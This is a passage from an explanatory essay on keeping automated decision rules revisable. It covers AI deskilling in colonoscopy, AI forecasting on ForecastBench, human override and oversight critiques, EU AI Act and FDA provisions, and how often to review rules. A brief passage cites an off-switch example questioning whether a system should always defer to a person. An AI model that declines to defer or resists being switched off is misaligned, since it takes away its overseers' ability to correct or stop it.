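Among experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. The figure for adenomas in Poland was 0.69, below that range, though the two studies' ranges overlap. Less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI, but the researchers found no sign of a lasting gain or loss once they accounted for which doctor did each examination. Evidence about this group is limited because three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

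*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Deskilling is therefore a reasonable concern, but the evidence for it over a period of months is mixed. Neither the Polish study nor the Norwegian trial can show what happens to doctors who have used AI for ten years or who have never worked without it.

### AI now forecasts about as well as top human forecasters

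Recent forecasting results make it hard to maintain a common argument for human judgement, that people can look ahead while software only knows the past. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reports that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the leading language models on this test.

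In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. AI systems had matched superforecasters in May on the test's questions drawn from data series, such as economic statistics. On the questions drawn from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events, a system from the company Cassi AI became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

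The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems answering newer questions. It cautions that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. It says the results are more consistent with AI systems matching superforecasters than outperforming them.

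Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that a comparison with people's performance in 2024 isn't a live contest. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute concedes the point. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a different problem, that forecasters receive the current market price when they answer the market questions. By August, none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten that price after correction for the number of comparisons. A high rank on those questions may therefore depend a lot on staying close to that price.

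People have had a clearer advantage in forecasting contests. *AI forecasting in 2026* reviews contests on the site Metaculus, where AI systems scored below professional forecasters in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The gap was statistically significant in three of those quarters and largest in the last. Individual systems still trailed the professionals on the site's leaderboard at the time of the review.

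AI systems may be able to forecast as well as experts, though this is not yet established. If they can, the claim that only people can anticipate change is weaker. A town could ask an AI system every year how likely traffic on a certain lane is to double, and might get as good an answer as an expert's. But in these tests, the forecaster is given the questions. To notice that a rule is outdated, a person often has to think of the question first, for example by wondering whether a planned hospital will change what the lane is for. ForecastBench does not measure that ability, and the experiments on human overrides don't show that people are especially good at it.

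### Skill at detecting change and the authority to decide

Every forecasting question in these tests eventually gets an answer that everyone can check, but a question about what people want may not have one. *Data Looks Backward* (Brown, 2026), a consultant's essay prompted by the ForecastBench results, suggests asking whether a decision is mostly about what will happen or mostly about what people want to happen. Brown would let a model handle most of the reordering of a shop's stock, because the goal is settled and the order follows from the forecast. Deciding to make a new kind of product also involves a forecast, but the forecast can't determine what the company should try to become.

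The same division applies to a town's drainage. Suppose an AI system studies past votes and predicts, with 95% confidence, that the council would choose to store storm water rather than drain it quickly. The council still has not decided anything, and even a correct prediction does not give the system the authority to decide for it. Council members might hear objections from residents beside the proposed basin and change their minds, or they might vote as predicted and have to answer for it at the next election.

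Most of the evidence on overrides is about skill at prediction, and it suggests that people often make a good system's predictions worse. This is a reason to limit overrides based on a hunch about the facts, but not to let the system choose its own goal. It also weakens the case for a system that always defers, since in the off-switch example deferring was better only if the person erred less than about 18% of the time.

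Giving someone authority does not give them skill, either. A law can require a person to oversee an automated system, but that person may still lack the time, information or practice to notice a problem. Likewise, a town council can change the culvert tool's goal even if no member has ever read a rainfall table, but only if someone tells them that the tool still selects pipes for fast drainage.

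## How to keep automated rules open to revision

A town can make it more likely that someone notices an outdated rule and tells the council. For each rule, it can record why the rule exists and what would show that it has failed, set a review date, and name someone who may suspend it. It can also study cases where staff overrode the tool, and keep another way of sizing pipes. Most of the evidence for these practices comes from individual cases, with little from controlled tests.

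### Recording reasons and warning signs

The record starts with the background reason for the rule, then lists what has to stay true for the rule to serve it. For the culvert tool, it might look like this:

| What the tool assumes | Sign that this has changed | Who watches for it |
|---|---|---|
| The rainfall figures describe today's storms | NOAA publishes new figures, or culverts overflow more often than expected | Town engineer |
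| The road is minor and drivers have a detour | Someone applies to build a clinic or school on it, or the detour closes | Planning office |
| The town wants water to drain away quickly | The council adopts another drainage policy, or villages downstream report more floods | Council clerk |

Software can watch the rain gauges, but a drift alarm on rainfall will not respond to the other two changes.

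A sign that a rule is outdated works better with a numerical threshold, because people can explain away any single flood. Suppose a town has 100 culverts, each with a 1% yearly chance of overflowing, so it expects five overflows in five years. It agrees to re-examine the rainfall figures if it counts ten or more in that time. If the risk hasn't changed, there is about a 3% chance of an unnecessary review. If the risk has doubled, the count has only about a 54% chance of reaching ten, so the town also needs a set review date. These calculations assume that culverts overflow independently, but one storm can flood many of them.

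A record of where a rule came from helps only if someone consults it. The published reason for the race adjustment helped critics of the kidney formula, but it was in print for two decades before the profession acted. Nakayashiki's AI agents usually obeyed a withdrawn ban unless they looked up its source.

### Review dates and expiry dates

A rule with an expiry date, or sunset clause, lapses unless someone renews it, while a rule with only a review date stays in force if nobody does anything.

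American states have had mixed results with sunset clauses. Between 1976 and 1981, 36 states passed laws that would close public agencies unless legislators renewed them. The political scientist Richard Kearney reported in 1990 that about a third of those states had since repealed or suspended their laws. The reviews took a lot of time and led to few closures.

The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of September 2001, is a better-known example. It set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in 2020. In 2015, it narrowed one of those two by ending the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The expiry date forced a vote that year, but the decisive information had come from Edward Snowden's leaks two years earlier.

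Rules that still work should be renewed, so a high renewal rate does not prove that the reviews failed. The danger is that reviewers will renew rules without checking whether they still work. The town could reduce this risk by requiring new evidence for each line of the record, gathered by someone who did not build the tool.

A duty to review rules can also precede a real change to them. The EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, requires regular review of its list of banned practices. In July 2026 the EU added systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites both the review duty and the spread of such systems since the original law, but it does not show that the duty made legislators act sooner.

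### Someone who can stop the tool

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes what can happen when nobody has effective authority over a system. Ration shops in India used Aadhaar, which identifies people by their fingerprints and other physical features, to decide who could collect subsidised food. People whose identity check failed could go without. The book applies two tests of human control. "Tracking" means that the system's behaviour responds to people's reasons, and "tracing" means that someone who understood the behaviour and could influence it is answerable for it. The ration shops' use of Aadhaar failed both tests, because the system did not respond to the constitutional commitment to food and no identifiable person was effectively responsible for a refusal.

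An outdated culvert tool also fails the tracking test, because its designs have not changed with the town's reasons. The town could let its engineer suspend the tool at one site or all of them, but allow only the council to change the goal. The engineer could then act on a doubt before the council's next meeting without taking over its decision.

An organisation can realistically suspend a tool only if it has something else to use. The aluminium producer described earlier had experts who could take over from its control system. Laboratories could drop the old kidney formula within about two years of the task force's first meeting, partly because researchers had developed a replacement. If the expiry date for a council's pipe-sizing tool falls in the storm season and nobody can size a pipe by hand, the council will renew the tool whatever the review finds.

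The town's engineers could size five culverts a year by hand before looking at the tool's answers. The evidence on deskilling is too mixed to show that they would otherwise lose the ability, but the exercise takes little work and also gives the council independent results to compare with the tool's.

### Learning from overrides

An override log should record the tool's answer, the person's answer, the reason for the change and, later, the outcome. Suppose the town's engineers overrode 6 of 200 designs last year and 24 of 200 this year. The rise alone proves little, because it could come from a new engineer who distrusts software. But if the engineers gave the same reason for 18 of the 24 overrides, that the site should store water, the council has good grounds to review the tool's goal.

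The reasons for the overrides matter because outcomes alone can be misleading. If the town scores each override by how fast the water drained, the tool's old objective, all 18 will look like mistakes. The override log also leaves out bad designs that nobody questioned, so a reviewer should examine a random sample of accepted designs too.

Studies of overrides show that records of them can be informative. For example, a court has to compare many of its judges' decisions with the outcomes to tell which judges improve on a bail algorithm. But outside researchers made these comparisons afterwards, and their findings do not show that organisations that keep such records revise their rules any sooner.

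### Green's objection to human oversight

As a simpler safeguard, many governments require a person to oversee the system. Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, thinks this often makes matters worse. His survey of 41 such policies, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), found two flaws, the second of which follows from the first.

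The first flaw is that people cannot do the checking that the policies require. In a 2019 experiment, Green and Yiling Chen gave participants a pretrial case file, with or without an algorithm's risk score. Those who saw the score still made less accurate predictions than the algorithm alone, and they could not judge its accuracy well. Working conditions add to the difficulty. Green, quoted by Hindi (2025) in *Green*, says that overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review.

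The second flaw is that requiring oversight makes a bad system look safe. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will check it. When the algorithm does harm, the agency and the company that sold it can blame that person.

Green would therefore require an agency, before it adopts a system, to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Under the first stage, Allegheny County could rely on staff to catch some of the risks that its child-welfare tool underestimated, but the evidence would not support relying on them to protect families whom the tool had wrongly flagged.

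*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that human oversight can work, but that overseers need enough power over the system, access to the relevant facts, control over their own actions and the right intentions. It accepts that results are mixed and that remedies such as training and confidence scores do not help consistently. It also considers a more basic criticism, that organisations adopt many AI systems because they expect them to decide better than experts, so it is unclear why an expert should correct them. The paper's conditions help to explain why oversight fails, but listing them does not show that ordinary agencies can meet them.

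*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests another reply, matching the form of oversight to the stakes. A person can approve each decision, monitor the system and step in on exceptions, or set its objectives and review its overall results. In the town, an engineer could approve every culvert decision on the hospital road and check a sample of the rest, while the council reviews the goal. Green's evidence is strongest against having people approve individual decisions. It applies much less to the council's review, which does not require anyone to judge a particular pipe better than the tool does.

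Green's alternative is an untested proposal. On its own it does not solve the problem of ageing, because a justification that was sound at adoption can become outdated when conditions change, just as a rule can. Green also proposes tracking overrides, which would provide some later evidence, but giving the approval an expiry date would do more to address the problem.

### What European and American law requires

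Two articles of the EU AI Act apply directly to the supervision of "high-risk" systems in use. This category includes software for hiring and for judging creditworthiness.

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, detect malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to give them training, authority and support.

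According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, providers (the companies that supply the systems) must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to check whether the system still complies with the Act's technical requirements.

The EU postponed the main duties in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. *Article 113* does not postpone Article 72, which therefore applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. Article 72 will have little practical effect before the later dates, however, because the requirements that providers must check are postponed. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template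 for monitoring plans.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including medical AI. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a significant change to a device. Under a 2022 law, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a program that finds tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and commit to releasing the new version only if it misses no more tumours than the old one. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

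| Provision | Must anyone check whether performance has held? | Must anyone ask whether the purpose is still right? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers must be able to monitor the system and detect malfunctions | No, but they can stop a system that threatens people's rights |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Yes, throughout the system's lifetime | No |
| FDA change control plan | Yes, for each planned change | No, and changes must stay within the device's intended use |

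If the bank keeps charging builders a high interest rate after the recession, the provider of its credit model would find that the predictions were still accurate. Article 72 would not require the provider to ask whether the high rate was causing the defaults. Solozobov points out another weakness, which is that such monitoring duties assume access to outcomes that may not exist yet.

The AI Act may also give companies a reason to leave old designs alone. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate rule for systems meant for public authorities. This spares companies from rebuilding products that were lawful when they sold them. But a provider that thinks its model needs a thorough redesign could avoid the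 new duties by skipping it. It is not yet known whether companies will do this.

### What revision costs

One reason not to revise rules too often is that people, including those in other parts of the same organisation, plan around them. Rahman and Tabassum note that a sudden shift in a credit model's scores can require a bank to get its lending thresholds reapproved by risk committees and regulators, even if the new model is better. Staff also have to relearn what a score of 600 usually means.

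Updates can introduce errors. In the same study, recalibrating the credit model every year cut its average calibration error from 3.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but made its performance less steady from year to year. Each correction was based on a single year's loans, so it probably reacted to chance variation as well as to real change. Of two schedules that each retrained the model once, the one with two recalibrations was steadier but had a higher average calibration error (3.2 points) than the one with a single recalibration (2.6 points). These results come from nine years of one dataset, so the small differences may not hold elsewhere.

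Reviews also take time from the few people who understand the system. Requiring a full review of every rule every year would probably lead to the same routine renewals that weakened the sunset laws.

### How often to review a rule

A simple calculation shows how stakes and speed of change should set the interval. Let C be the cost of a review, T the number of years between reviews, h the yearly chance that the rule goes out of date, and L the yearly loss from using it once it has. The chance of a change between two reviews is roughly hT. On average it comes halfway through, so the outdated rule stays in use for T/2 years. The average yearly cost is then:

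C/T + hLT/2

This is lowest when T = √(2C/(hL)). Suppose a review of the culvert tool costs $10,000, the tool has a 5% chance of going out of date each year, and using it once it is outdated costs $40,000 a year.

| Years between reviews | Yearly cost of reviews | Yearly loss from outdated rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| 2 | $5,000 | $2,000 | $7,000 |
| 3 | $3,333 | $3,000 | $6,333 |
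| 5 | $2,000 | $5,000 | $7,000 |

The best interval is about 3.2 years, but anything from two to five years is nearly as good, so rough estimates are enough. If the stakes are four times as high, or conditions change four times as fast, the interval should halve. The formula works only when a change between reviews is fairly unlikely.

It also assumes that every review detects the change. If each review has only a 50% chance of doing so, the outdated rule lasts three times as long on average, 1.5T years instead of 0.5T. If each type of review is held at its best interval, the cheap review that misses half of all changes costs the town about $11,000 a year in total. A review that costs twice as much but detects every change lowers the total to about $8,900, even though it takes place less often. A town with little staff time should therefore prefer a few thorough reviews to many quick ones.

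For some systems, the wait for outcomes limits how often it is useful to review accuracy. Solozobov reports that in regulated finance, a suspected problem can take six months or more to confirm because outcomes arrive late and any new software must be checked before it goes live. Monthly accuracy reviews of such a model would mostly cover the same evidence, but a review of its purpose does not have to wait for outcomes.

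Different parts of one rule can therefore be reviewed at different times. The town could check its rainfall figures whenever NOAA publishes new ones, and the 1% standard whenever the planning office approves a building that changes what a road is for. It could ask each newly elected council whether to keep the drainage goal. It could also schedule a review every few years in case nobody notices the other signs that one is due.
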